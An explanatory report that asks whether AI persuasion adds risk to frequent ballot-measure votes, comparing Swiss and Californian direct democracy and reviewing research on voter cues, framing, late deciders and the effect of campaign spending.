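# Risks from AI persuasion in frequent direct-democracy votes

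## How frequent popular votes work

In direct democracy, citizens vote on laws or constitutional changes themselves instead of leaving all such decisions to elected representatives. Many countries use it occasionally, as Britain did in 2016 to decide on its membership of the European Union. Switzerland uses it most often, and held 625 of the 1,372 national votes on policy questions worldwide between 1900 and 2023, according to Kübler (2024), in *Citizen participation through direct legislation*. New Zealand and Liechtenstein come next, with 117 and 115. The United States has never held such a vote nationally, but 26 of its states let citizens force a statewide one by petition, according to Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy and Ballot Measures*. California is the most populous of these states.

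AI systems can now argue a political case with a voter one to one. Does this add a risk specific to places that often make law by popular vote, beyond any effect it has on elections and parliaments everywhere? If so, which rules or habits could reduce that risk?

### Routes to the ballot

A ballot measure is any policy question that voters decide, whoever put it on the ballot. A popular initiative is a proposal that citizens write and bring to a vote by collecting signatures. A referendum is a vote on something that a parliament or government has already adopted or proposed. Citizens can demand one by petitioning against a law that parliament has just passed, or the legislature can send the question to voters because the constitution requires it or because it chooses to. Usage varies. Matsusaka, for example, uses "referendum" for all ballot measures, including initiatives.

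The measures on the Swiss ballot of 29 November 2026 got there in three ways. Citizens had petitioned for a ban on noisy fireworks and for a change in how the state taxes married couples. Opponents of parliament's new law loosening arms export rules had forced a vote on it. A rise in value-added tax went to voters automatically because the Swiss constitution sets the maximum rates. Voters accepted the fireworks ban and the arms law but rejected both tax measures, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026).

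Kübler gives the Swiss thresholds. California's are in its Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* and Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*.

| | Switzerland (national votes) | California (statewide votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Popular initiative | 100,000 signatures within 18 months; constitutional changes only | 546,651 signatures for an ordinary law, 874,641 for a constitutional amendment |
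| Referendum at citizens' demand | 50,000 signatures within 100 days of the law's publication | 546,651 signatures |
| Referendum that the legislature refers | Compulsory for constitutional changes and for joining supranational or collective-security bodies | Compulsory for constitutional amendments; also used for some laws, such as large bond issues |
| Needed to pass | Majority of votes; for constitutional changes, also a majority of cantons | Majority of votes |

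A Yes vote changes the law in an initiative, but in a referendum demanded by citizens it keeps the text that parliament passed, so the people who forced the vote campaign for No. Swiss citizens challenged only about 5% of parliament's acts this way in the decade before Kübler wrote, and voters upheld more than 70% of those.

### A Swiss initiative, from petition to count

In June 2026 the Swiss voted on whether to keep the country's population below ten million. The Swiss People's Party, a right-wing party in the national government, had started collecting signatures on 4 July 2023 and had until January 2025 to finish. After nine months, in April 2024, it handed 114,805 signatures to the Federal Chancellery, which runs national votes. The Chancellery accepted 114,430 of them, according to Gianola's *Volksinitiative «Keine 10-Millionen-Schweiz! (Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative)»*.

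The proposal then went to the Swiss government, called the Federal Council, and to parliament. They cannot rewrite an initiative, but they can recommend a Yes or a No and offer voters a milder counter-proposal. The Federal Council asked parliament to recommend a No and make no counter-proposal. Parliament agreed in December 2025, when the lower chamber voted against the initiative by 123 to 67 and the upper chamber by 30 to 9.

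Before each vote the state sends voters an official booklet. The one for June, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates* (2026), gives a good idea of what a conscientious voter had to work with. It printed the exact question, the text of the constitutional article, the tallies from both chambers and several pages of explanation. The proposal was more complicated than the slogan on the posters. If the population passed 9.5 million before 2050, the government would have to act, particularly on asylum and family reunification. If it passed ten million and stayed there for two years, Switzerland would eventually have to cancel its agreement with the European Union on the free movement of people, and six other treaties would lapse with it. Part of the booklet was advocacy. The government argued its case over two pages, and the initiative's sponsors had two pages of their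 own, for which they alone were responsible, including the wording.

Polls pointed to a close result. On 14 June, 54.79% voted No, on a turnout of 58.86%, according to IamExpat's *SVP's “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote* (2026). The initiative would have changed the Swiss constitution, which requires a double majority of more than half of all votes cast and a majority in at least 12 of 23 cantons. (Switzerland has 26 cantons, its equivalent of states, but six of them count as halves.) The initiative won neither majority. A reform of civilian service, the alternative to military service for conscientious objectors, was on the same ballot. It was an ordinary law that opponents had challenged by petition, so it needed only a majority of the national vote, and it passed with 52.5%, as Swissinfo reported.

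The population cap initiative took almost three years from the first signature to the count. For more than two of those years, anyone who wanted to influence the outcome knew the vote was coming.

### A Californian proposition

California's procedure gives elected politicians a much smaller role. Proposition 3 of November 2026, for example, is an initiative to make permanent a temporary income tax on people earning more than about $371,000 a year, with the proceeds going to public education. Before anyone could circulate the petition, the state's attorney general had to write a title and summary. The two official proponents then needed 874,641 signatures, or 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Once sponsors have a quarter of the required signatures, the legislature must later hold public hearings on the proposal. But it may not amend the measure or keep it off the ballot,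 as the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics* explains. The state's government and legislature issue no official recommendation, which is the largest difference from Switzerland.

The California Secretary of State (2026) mails a guide to every voting household, and the ballot has a short label for each proposition. In *General Election*, Johnson (2026) sent county officials the labels for all 14 propositions in July, when courts could still order changes. Each label has a title, a short description, a note on how the measure would affect public finances and, where the two sides submitted any, the names of supporters and opponents. The California Teachers Association and the California Taxpayers Association were on opposite sides of Proposition 3. Such names work as cues, simple signals that let a voter decide without studying the proposal.

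Titles also matter, and neutral ones are hard to write. Proposition 39, which newspapers call the voter ID measure, went out in July under the title "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". The title accurately describes a central provision, but it also frames the issue so that one consideration weighs more than others, and the sponsors would surely have worded it differently.

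Proposition 3 passed, with nearly 59% in favour in the count early the next morning (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). It was one of many decisions on the ballot, which also included eight statewide executive offices, from governor to superintendent of schools, two Supreme Court justices, and seats in the state legislature and in Congress. Many cities added a race for mayor. Some of the propositions also interacted. Proposition 40 would impose a one-time tax on billionaires, while Propositions 41 and 42 would each void a conflicting measure that won fewer Yes votes. A voter who wanted the tax had to notice this and vote against Propositions 41 and 42, whose titles were quite different.

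### How often people vote, and how many turn out

Switzerland votes on a few questions at a time, several times a year. In 2026 it held national votes in March, June, September and November, with two proposals in June, two in September and four in November. Cantons and municipalities also hold their own votes. Since 2011, California has allowed initiatives only at statewide general elections, which come every second November, so many measures share one ballot. Voters faced ten propositions in 2024 and 14 in 2026. The legislature can still call a special election for a measure it refers, as it did in November 2025 for Proposition 50, on congressional district boundaries. A campaigner in Switzerland therefore competes with one to three other proposals for voters' attention, while a campaigner in California competes with about a dozen and a race for governor.

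Swiss voters decided fewer than one initiative a year until 1970 and have decided more than four a year in this century, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's referendum habit* (2026), first published in the Financial Times. The number of signatures an initiative needs has not changed since 1977, when the population was two-thirds of today's, and parliament has signalled that it will allow trials of electronic signatures. By May 2026 voters had accepted only 26 of 229 initiatives. Of the five decided since then, they accepted only the fireworks ban.

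Turnout is moderate in both Switzerland and California. Chronicle.lu's *Swiss reject population cap in referendum avoiding EU clash* puts the recent Swiss average at 48%, so June's 59% was unusually high. In California, turnout depends largely on the candidates. In 2022, the last comparable year, 10.9 million of 21.9 million registered voters, just under half, voted for governor, and not everyone who votes for governor votes on every proposition. The final figure for 2026 is not yet available because the state has until 11 December to certify the results.

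### Who campaigns

Small groups of citizens rarely start initiatives on their own. Research at the universities of Bern and Lausanne, cited by Swissinfo, shows that parties, interest groups and campaign organisations increasingly launch Swiss initiatives. The pollster Michael Hermann describes the initiative as partly a marketing instrument that parties use during election campaigns. A governing party can easily end up opposing its own government, as the People's Party did over the population cap.

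Business is the largest source of money for ballot-measure campaigns in California. By Matsusaka's figures, these campaigns spent $4.2 billion between 2000 and 2020, compared with $1.5 billion for all state legislative campaigns. Corporations supplied $2.0 billion of the ballot-measure money, and unions and rich individuals supplied about $0.64 billion each. In a 2020 contest over whether drivers for Uber, Lyft and similar companies could remain independent contractors, the companies contributed $205 million and the unions opposing them contributed $19 million. The ballot-measure campaigns of November 2026 spent nearly $1 billion in total, a record.

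Popular votes differ from candidate elections in ways that affect persuasion. A ballot normally prints a party's name beside a candidate's, and many voters decide on that alone. Ballot measures carry no such label, though parties do issue recommendations. An elected politician who won by misleading people must face them again in a few years, whereas a committee formed to pass one measure can dissolve the day after the vote. Candidates also run on many positions at once and may have to explain how they fit together, while a measure puts a single position to voters. In March 2024 the Swiss voted for an extra monthly pension payment each year, at an initial cost of more than 4 billion francs annually. In November 2026, 55.2% of voters rejected a tax rise that would have covered about a third of that cost.

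The result is also harder to undo. When a measure amends the constitution in California or Switzerland, only another popular vote can reverse it.

### Persuading, mobilising and deceiving

Persuasion means changing what people think of a measure, or how they will vote on it, through arguments, facts or appeals. Researchers usually report it as a persuasion effect, which is the average difference, in percentage points, in opinion or vote between people who received a message and a comparison group who did not. Mobilisation means getting people who already agree to vote, without changing their opinions.

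A campaign gains more by persuading an opposing voter to switch sides than by turning out a new supporter, because a switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The civilian service law passed by 52.5% to 47.5%, so its opponents could have reversed the result by winning over slightly more than 2.5 of every 100 people who voted. If they had only turned out new voters, they would have needed more than five additional No votes for every 100 cast. At that day's turnout, about one in fourteen of the people who stayed at home would have had to vote, all of them No.

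Deception means giving people a false belief about what a measure does, who is behind a message, or when and how to vote. It can be used to persuade voters or to keep the other side's supporters at home. Matsusaka imagines a "Forest Preservation Initiative" that lets the timber industry cut more trees. Real cases are usually less clear. Posters in the Swiss campaign of June 2026 carried the claim that only 10% of immigrants were skilled workers whom the country needed, and whether that was a lie depends largely on who counts as needed. The distinction between deception and other persuasion matters for AI because a law against false statements could apply to a deepfake (a realistic recording or image made with AI of something that never happened) but not to a chatbot (an AI system that converses in text or speech) that argued one side of a ballot measure accurately and well to a million voters.

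## How voters make up their minds on a ballot measure

Voters usually start with a predisposition, a standing attitude such as party loyalty that inclines them one way before the campaign begins. Cues then connect the ballot measure to that attitude, as when someone who trusts the unions learns that the unions oppose it. Arguments, whether from a neighbour or a chatbot, supply reasons or raise doubts. Finally, the voter votes or abstains. People take these steps in any order and often skip some, but the sequence is useful because a campaign can do very different things at each step.

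### What a campaign can change

Voters' predispositions are the hardest to shift in a few weeks, and on some issues they largely determine the result. The Swiss government pays for a survey after every national vote. For *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), the polling institute gfs.bern questioned 3,305 eligible voters. It found that 95% of the Swiss People's Party's sympathisers had voted for the party's population cap, compared with 10% of sympathisers of the Social Democrats and the Greens. Support was 68% among people with little trust in the Federal Council and 33% among those who trusted it most. People who felt close to no party split almost evenly, with 51% of those who voted choosing Yes. A campaign might hope to win these people over, but only 35% of them voted.

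Cues are easier to influence. A campaign can publicise an endorsement, hide an awkward one or invent one, and it can affect which cue seems relevant. The Federal Council recommended a Yes to the civilian service law, but support was 52% or 53% whether or not voters trusted the Council. Voters were divided by their trust in the army. Only 26% of people with little trust in it voted for the law, compared with 78% of those who trusted it most. Opponents had argued that the law would take helpers away from care homes and schools. If more voters had seen it as a law about care, they might have divided differently.

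Voters can agree that a problem exists and still reject the proposed solution. In the June survey, 77% of voters agreed that population growth was overloading Switzerland's housing, transport, schools and hospitals, and so did 62% of those who had voted against the cap. Similarly, 52% of the people who voted against the civilian service law agreed that Switzerland had to secure the army's strength for the long term. An experiment that measures only whether a message makes people agree with a statement can therefore overstate how many votes the message would change.

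At the last step, a campaign can remind its supporters to vote, or make its opponents so unsure that they don't vote. Of the people who didn't vote in June, 16% told gfs.bern that they had been unable to decide.

### Voting by shortcut

Most people lack the time or inclination to study a statute. The standard argument that this need not matter comes from California, where the November 1988 ballot had 29 propositions, including five rival measures on insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, the insurance industry sponsored two of the five and trial lawyers sponsored a third. A state legislator and a dissident insurance executive were behind the fourth, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader was behind Proposition 103, the only one that passed. Insurers made the choice harder by channelling some of their money through groups that looked like consumer organisations.

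For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters in the Los Angeles area as they left the polls. He asked them which of five insurance measures would bring in particular policies, such as discounts for good drivers or a limit on lawyers' fees, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure. He then compared the votes of people with different levels of knowledge. Knowing the industry's position largely made up for not knowing insurance law in detail. Poorly informed voters who knew it came within 2.5 percentage points of well-informed voters on all five measures, while those who did not were between 8 and 49 points away, with the widest gap on Nader's proposal.

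Lupia's way of scoring knowledge made the match look closer than it was. People who left an answer blank got credit for every measure that lacked the policy in question, so some guessers counted as well informed. With a score that deducts points for wrong answers, the gap for people who had the cue grows to between 3 and 8 points, compared with 11 to 36 points for people who had neither the cue nor much knowledge. The pattern is weaker but still present. The study also only compares different kinds of people, and those who know where the insurers stand may well follow politics more closely in ways that four questions about car insurance would miss.

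Voters can use endorsements as a shortcut only if somebody credible has taken a visible position. In his doctoral dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) used a mathematical model, laboratory experiments and a survey to study what happens when nobody has. He found that rational voters who lack the right kind of information can vote for the outcome they like least, and that well-funded interests can exploit this. His later work with Mathew McCubbins set out what makes an endorsement worth following. The endorser has to know the subject and have interests that the voter can recognise. It also helps if lying carries a penalty, if someone can check the claim, or if the endorser has visibly spent money, since that indicates how much the group cares. A group with an invented name and an undisclosed sponsor appears to meet these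 conditions but does not.

A second Californian exit poll examined whether people's votes matched what they wanted. Lupia had compared voters with one another but had not asked this. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people at 13 polling places in San Diego in November 2008. They studied Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to produce half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview they asked whether people wanted much more renewable power even if it meant higher bills. About eight minutes later they asked how people had voted. They also tested whether people knew that the target was 50%, that the measure put no limit on rises in bills, and that the power companies opposed it.

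Only 2.4% of respondents could answer all three knowledge questions. As in 1988, people who knew the cue voted much like people who knew the facts. But people who knew neither the cue nor the facts were just as likely to vote in line with their stated preference. Overall, about a quarter voted against the preference they had given.

Cues may still be useful. The study divided 717 usable interviews among many combinations of knowledge and preference, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Proposition 7 was also a simpler choice than the one among five rival insurance plans. The ballot label included the 50% target and a warning that the effect on electricity prices was uncertain, which may have been enough for voters who knew nothing about the measure beforehand. If so, the ballot wording matters most to these voters.

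Voters also vote against cues they know well. In September 2026, the Swiss People's Party backed an initiative to write a strict form of neutrality into the constitution, a cause closely associated with its elder statesman Christoph Blocher. Fehlmann (2026) reported in *Blocher mochte nicht einmal seine eigenen Reihen überzeugen* that many of the party's voters rejected the initiative, according to a survey after the vote.

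### Familiar and unfamiliar issues

How much opinion can shift during a campaign depends heavily on the issue. In a 2002 article, *Opinion Change and Voting Behaviour in Referendums*, the Canadian political scientist Lawrence LeDuc placed popular votes on a scale from stable to volatile. At the stable end, people have argued about the issue for years and the parties take their usual sides, so voters can decide by ideology or party. At the volatile end, the issue is new, or the parties are divided internally or in unfamiliar alliances, so voters have to form an opinion during the campaign. They can also reverse one, as Canadians did in 1992 when they rejected the Charlottetown Accord, a package of constitutional changes that had begun with a clear lead.

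Hanspeter Kriesi and his colleagues found much the same contrast within Switzerland. For their 2012 book, *Political Communication in Direct Democratic Campaigns*, they followed three campaigns and interviewed the same voters more than once. Two of the campaigns were about asylum and naturalisation, which the Swiss had debated many times. The third was about a technical reform of company taxation, which passed with 50.5% of the vote. On the two familiar issues, the campaign mainly moved voters towards the side they were already predisposed to favour. More voters started without an opinion on the tax reform, so the campaign and the parties' recommendations had more room to influence them.

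Kriesi concluded that, overall, these campaigns did more to enlighten voters than to manipulate them. This is reassuring, but the finding comes from contests in which both sides were well organised and argued in public.

### When Swiss voters decided

After each Swiss vote, pollsters ask people when they made up their minds. On the population cap, 73% of voters said in June that their choice had been clear from the start. Another 22% decided during the campaign and 5% at the last moment. On the civilian service law, the figures were 61%, 30% and 10%. The comparison is more useful with the four measures in gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026) included.

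| Measure (2026) | Found it hard to understand | Average importance (0–10) | Decided from the start | Decided during the campaign | Decided at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the broadcasting fee (March) | 7% | 7.5 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Population cap (June) | 15% | 8.1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Climate fund (March) | 19% | 6.2 | 66% | 21% | 12% |
| Civilian service law (June) | 20% | 6.4 | 61% | 30% | 10% |
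| Separate taxation of spouses (March) | 22% | 7.6 | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Right to cash (March) | 26% | 5.6 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

In general, the harder people found a measure, the fewer had decided on it from the start, although the civilian service law and the separate taxation of spouses tied at 61%. Importance predicted the timing of decisions much less well. Voters rated the separate taxation of spouses as slightly more important than the broadcasting fee, yet twice as many left the tax decision until the campaign or later. Six votes are too few to prove a rule, and people may call a question easy because they settled it early. Still, the pattern fits what LeDuc and Kriesi describe.

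All these figures rely on voters' recollections. gfs.bern questioned people during the three weeks after the June vote, when they knew the result and might want to justify the ballot they had cast. People who wavered in April may sincerely remember having been sure all along, so the true share of early deciders is probably lower. People who had voted were also over-represented in the sample by 20 points, which the institute had to correct by weighting the answers.

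"From the start" is also vague. The People's Party had campaigned on immigration for many years, so a voter who had already decided when the posters appeared in spring may have been persuaded earlier. These surveys can show roughly how many people are still open to persuasion in the final weeks, but they reveal little about influence that works slowly over years.

Some voters find it hard to explain their choice afterwards. When asked, 36% of people who had voted for the civilian service law gave no reason, compared with 7% of those who had voted for the population cap. Only 3% named a recommendation as their main reason for supporting the law. Either recommendations influence voters without their noticing, or voters prefer not to tell an interviewer that they followed their party's advice. In both cases, it seems that a persuasive speaker could have changed the votes of people who cannot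 give a reason for them.

### Framing and the wording on the ballot

Proposition 7 was about renewable energy to its supporters, while its opponents advertised the missing limit on electricity bills. Both frames were accurate.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when such frames compete. Participants read randomly assigned combinations of arguments about a plan to limit a city's outward growth, then gave their opinions of it. The strong arguments were about protecting open space and the plan's economic costs, and others were deliberately weak. A strong frame on its own moved opinion in the expected direction. When people read a strong frame from each side, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. Repeating a frame added little. A weak argument could backfire when people read it alongside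 a strong one from the other side.

The experiment gave both sides equal attention at the same time, which seldom happens in a campaign. In a 2010 follow-up, *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by weeks. The later message tended to have more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed a firm opinion after the first message were less swayed by the later one. For a ballot measure, this suggests that a message in the last few days has an advantage if nobody has time to answer it.

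Party cues can outweigh arguments. Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They told some participants that the two American parties were far apart on an issue and others that the parties were fairly close. The first group sided with their own party even when the other side had the better argument, while the quality of the argument mattered more to the second group. A well-known party position therefore makes voters harder to persuade, whether the arguments are good or merely clever.

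In *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan showed survey respondents different ballot descriptions of the same measure and gave some of them campaign arguments or endorsements as well. The description affected support among people who saw nothing else, but it mattered much less to those who also saw arguments or endorsements. By that reasoning, the blunt official title of California's voter ID measure in November 2026 probably changed few votes, because the parties have fought over the subject for years. A similar title on an obscure bond issue could change more.

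A frame can also fail to sway voters. The official name of the population cap included the word "sustainability", and its supporters argued that a limit would protect the country's natural resources. But only 5% of Yes voters gave the protection of natural resources as their main reason, and 3% gave sustainability, while 42% named immigration and 41% named the effects of growth, such as overcrowding and high rents. After decades of argument about immigration, voters recognized the measure as an immigration proposal despite its title.

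### The slide towards No

Proposals for change usually lose support as the vote approaches, as two Swiss initiatives did before the federal vote of September 2026. Seven weeks before the vote, gfs.bern's *1. SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 27 September 2026* (2026) found 47% in favour of an initiative on food security and 49% against. On the neutrality initiative, 42% were in favour and 54% against. A second poll, published nine days before the vote, found a clear majority against both, according to Le News' *Swiss voters look set to reject neutrality and food initiatives* (2026). In the end, 72.5% voted No on food and 70.1% voted No on neutrality, as Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reported.

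Support had fallen by almost 20 points on the food initiative and by 12 on neutrality. Opinion had been less settled on food, where 60% of likely voters had a firm intention in August, against 73% on neutrality. Only about 4% were undecided on either measure, so undecided voters cannot account for the change. The poll's margin of error (2.8 points) and differences in who turned out may explain some of it, but most of the rest must have come from people who had leaned towards Yes.

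Polls on ballot measures usually find few undecided voters. The political scientist Shaun Bowler found relatively few "don't know" answers across 34 initiatives between 2000 and 2012, according to *Can voters make decisions on initiatives*, a post from EVIC, a research centre at Reed College in Oregon. This is an encouraging sign that citizens can form a view, but the food initiative shows how weakly they can hold it.

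Part of the explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to vote for leaving things as they are, especially when unsure. This can be sensible, because a voter who wrongly rejects a good initiative may get another chance at it, whereas a mistaken constitutional amendment is hard to undo. Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan call this a "defensive no". Burnett and colleagues found possible signs of the bias in San Diego. Among people who wanted more renewable energy even if it meant higher bills, 35.7% voted against Proposition 7, while only 12.5% of those who did not want this voted for the measure.

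Another explanation is that voters learn about the measure during the campaign. Early polls measure reactions to an idea, such as safe food or clean power, and voters later learn about the text's costs and side effects. In August, most Swiss voters shared the food initiative's basic concerns but also found important objections to its details convincing. As Burnett and colleagues acknowledge, someone who likes renewable energy can reasonably decide that Proposition 7 was a bad way to get it. Better-educated and politically more knowledgeable people were more likely to vote against it, which suggests that confusion was not the only reason for voting No. Polls cannot separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute.

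Opponents have an easier task because voters need confidence in the whole package to vote Yes but only one serious doubt to vote No, and that doubt may differ from voter to voter. Nader's insurance measure led 50% to 34% in the Los Angeles Times' October poll. On election night the count was almost even, and the newspaper's *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* credited the insurers' expensive advertising with convincing many voters that their own premiums might rise.

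Support for initiatives tends to fall during the campaign, but there are many exceptions. The Swiss approved the extra pension payment in 2024 and the fireworks ban in November 2026. When opponents force a referendum on a law that parliament has passed, doubt favours the challengers, yet voters still uphold most such laws, apparently in part because the government and the larger parties support them. The government and these parties usually recommend a No on initiatives, so their advice and the voters' caution both favour rejection.

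For these reasons, a skilled persuader should find it easier to defeat a proposal than to pass one. A company fighting an initiative that would tax or regulate it only needs to make voters doubtful, while a group that wants voters to repeal an existing protection has to overcome their doubts.

### When a measure is most open to persuasion

Voters are easiest to persuade on a measure when they find it hard to understand and do not associate it with a party or an old dispute. Persuasion is easier still when the groups with a stake in the measure are silent, divided or campaigning under names voters do not recognize. Many voters are then likely to decide late, but whether they can change the result depends on how close the vote is.

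The votes of 2026 differed widely in how many late deciders, meaning people who made up their minds during the campaign or at the last moment, would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. On the civilian service law, a switch by 2.5% of voters would have been enough, a number equal to about one in sixteen late deciders. The equivalent was about one in nine on the separate taxation of spouses, which passed with 54.3%, and between one in five and one in six on the population cap. On the broadcasting fee, 61.9% voted No and only 19% had decided late, so supporters would have needed to switch a number equal to more than six in ten late deciders, some of whom were already on their side. Voters considered the population cap the most important measure of the current parliamentary term, but the result on the obscure civilian service law would have been easier to reverse.

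Obscurity also has a drawback for campaigners, because people who do not care about a subject are unlikely to read a leaflet or sit through an advertisement about it. In California they may leave that line of the ballot blank, as about 12% of the voters interviewed in San Diego did with Proposition 7. To persuade them, a campaigner needs a method that can reach them and hold their attention.

It also matters whether voters hear the other side. The Swiss booklet and the Californian voter guide give both cases to every voter who opens them. Rival campaigns answer each other's posters and advertisements, but they cannot answer a message they never see. When a voter hears one side in private shortly before the vote, the better guide to the effect is what Chong and Druckman found when people read a single strong frame with no reply.

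## What campaign spending does to the result

Until about 2005, most political scientists who studied ballot measures believed that money could defeat a proposal but could rarely pass one. Arthur Lupia and John Matsusaka summed up the research that way in a 2004 review. Stratmann noted in *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (2005) that other scholars had called sponsors' spending "largely wasted". The finding was reassuring, because it implied that a rich company could rarely buy a favourable law, but it was also odd, because companies kept paying for Yes campaigns.

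In *Financing Direct Democracy*, De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010) studied 329 Californian propositions from 1976 to 2004. Their first, conventional comparison adjusted for the type of measure and election but treated spending as if it were random. Each additional $1 million spent against a proposition was associated with a 4.1-point lower chance of passing, while each additional $1 million in favour was associated with a 0.3-point higher chance, too small to distinguish from zero. (Their spending figures are in 1982–84 dollars, each worth more than three of today's, unless stated otherwise.) Caitlin McMurtry and two co-authors found a similar pattern for opposition spending in 448 statewide measures from 2010 to 2024, with the odds of passing roughly 8–10% lower for each extra $1 million, according to WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass*.

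These figures describe which measures fail. They do not show what the money did.

### Sponsors spend most when they fear losing

Suppose that every $1 million spent in favour of an initiative adds one percentage point to its Yes vote. A popular initiative would get 58% without a campaign, so its sponsors spend only $1 million, and it passes with 59%. A second initiative, which would give one industry a tax break, would get 42% without a campaign, so the industry spends $7 million and loses with 49%. Someone who saw only the spending and the results would find that the industry spent $6 million more and did ten points worse. They might conclude that each extra million lowered the Yes vote by more than a point and a half, when it actually raised it by one point.

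Campaigns decide how much to spend partly by how well they expect to do, a problem called strategic spending. De Figueiredo and colleagues found direct signs of it in early polls on 34 Californian initiatives between 1998 and 2004. Sponsors spent about $250,000 more, in the dollars of the day, for every point by which the early poll was closer. They also spent about $15.6 million more when a proposal would benefit only one to three industries, and such proposals often start out unpopular. For example, Proposition 64 of 2004, which limited lawsuits against businesses, had 21% support in its first poll.

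Opponents' spending had no clear relation to the early polls. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that opponents wait to see how far support falls on its own before they spend money. If so, the conventional comparison hid the effect of Yes money but measured the effect of No money roughly correctly, which would explain the lopsided pattern in the older research.

Many older studies also mixed citizens' initiatives with measures that the legislature had put on the ballot. In California, the legislature's proposals in this sample needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers, so they usually had broad support before any campaign began. Their supporters spent less than $500,000 on average, and 70% of the proposals passed. Supporters of initiatives spent $3.6 million on average, and 43% of the initiatives passed. Pooling the two groups makes it look as if spending more in support of a measure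 doesn't help it pass.

### Comparing places that saw different advertising

One way around the problem is to compare counties within a single vote. Everyone in California votes on the same text, but television viewers in some counties see far more advertisements about it than viewers in others. Stratmann used this variation to study 18 measures between 2000 and 2004. He tested whether support was higher where supporters had advertised more, after adjusting for each measure's statewide popularity and each county's general tendency to vote Yes.

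An extra 100 supporting advertisements in a county were associated with a Yes vote 1.2 points higher, and an extra 100 opposing ones with a Yes vote 0.6 points lower, according to a commentary by de Figueiredo (2005), *How Much Does Money Matter in a Direct Democracy?* If anything, this is the reverse of the older view that opponents' spending has more effect. In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006), Stratmann again found supporters' advertising at least as effective as opponents'.

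De Figueiredo was impressed but questioned Stratmann's assumption that a county has one general willingness to vote Yes. Voters in a Republican county, for example, will support a tax cut and oppose a tax rise. If a campaign advertises where its proposal is already popular, the method will therefore overstate the effect of the advertising. Stratmann partly addressed this by using the Los Angeles Times' recommendations to sort measures into liberal and conservative groups, then analysing each group separately. The results held, but some measures, such as those on gambling or term limits, don't fit either group.

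Aspuru and Navarro (2023), in *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps*, a draft they call very preliminary, looked for differences in advertising that no campaign had chosen. American television markets cross state borders. Three Californian counties and part of a fourth belong to the market of Reno, Nevada, where most viewers cannot vote on a Californian proposition, so campaigns buy little time there regardless of how the Californian viewers feel about the measure. The draft compares such counties with their neighbours in the same state, for the 50 most heavily advertised American measures between 2010 and 2020.

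In these border counties, a one-standard-deviation increase in net advertising (about 2,200 more advertisements for one side than for the other) was associated with a gain of 2.46 percentage points in net vote share. Across all counties, one standard deviation was about 2,800 advertisements, and the associated gain was 2.13 points. Net vote share is one side's percentage minus the other's, so it changes by two points when one voter in a hundred switches sides. The gain in the Yes vote itself was therefore only 1.1 to 1.2 points.

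That is still a lot by the standards of American political advertising. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) used a similar border comparison for the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012 and found that one standard deviation more advertising moved the difference between the parties by about 0.5 points. The two effects can only be compared roughly, because a standard deviation is a different number of advertisements in each study. But a smaller effect in presidential elections makes sense, because the candidates carry party labels.

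Both ballot studies find that advertising works for supporters and opponents alike, but Stratmann's estimate of the effect of each supporting advertisement is about thirty times that of Aspuru and Navarro. The number of advertisements must explain part of the gap. Stratmann's average county saw 428 supporting and 190 opposing advertisements per measure. By 2020, the contest over the employment status of Uber and Lyft drivers involved almost 84,000 airings on Californian television, and another hundred on top of thousands can hardly add much. Aspuru and Navarro acknowledge as weaknesses that their draft assumes the thousandth advertisement has as much effect as the first, and that border counties may not resemble the rest of a state.

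### Predicting the money from the stakes

De Figueiredo and colleagues used a different method for the 137 measures in their data that citizens had put on the ballot. They looked for an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects how much a campaign can raise but doesn't otherwise influence how people vote. They chose the amount that particular industries stood to gain or lose, and whether those gains and losses would fall on a few industries or many. For example, casinos will give heavily to a campaign when a measure is worth billions to them, but they can't vote on it.

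The three authors read the state's summaries, scored every measure independently and took the middle score. They used these scores, along with other facts about the measure and the election, to predict how much each side would spend. Then they compared the results with the predicted spending instead of the actual spending. The predictions leave out any extra money a sponsor spent because of a worrying poll, so in principle that money can't distort the comparison.

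Estimated this way, spending helped both sides. Starting from average spending, another $100,000 in support raised a measure's chance of passing by about 1.4 percentage points, and another $100,000 in opposition lowered it by about 1.9. The difference between the two is within the margin of error. Neither side's spending had a detectable effect in presidential election years, perhaps because the presidential race overshadowed other campaigns.

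The exact numbers may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the first step predicted spending poorly, which can make the second step unreliable. Its F statistics, which measure how well the predictors work together, were about 2, whereas economists usually look for 10 or more from the instruments alone. Second, the instrument may also affect votes directly, since voters may dislike a measure because it would enrich one industry. The authors tried to address this by adjusting for how many citizens would gain or lose.

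The evidence for an effect on vote shares is weaker still. Across all 137 measures, Yes money had no clear effect on the percentage voting Yes. A clear effect appeared only among the 102 measures that received between 35% and 65% of the vote, and selecting measures by their outcome can distort the estimate. The paper reports this effect as about 0.9 percentage points per $100,000, but its published coefficients imply only about a quarter of a point at average spending.

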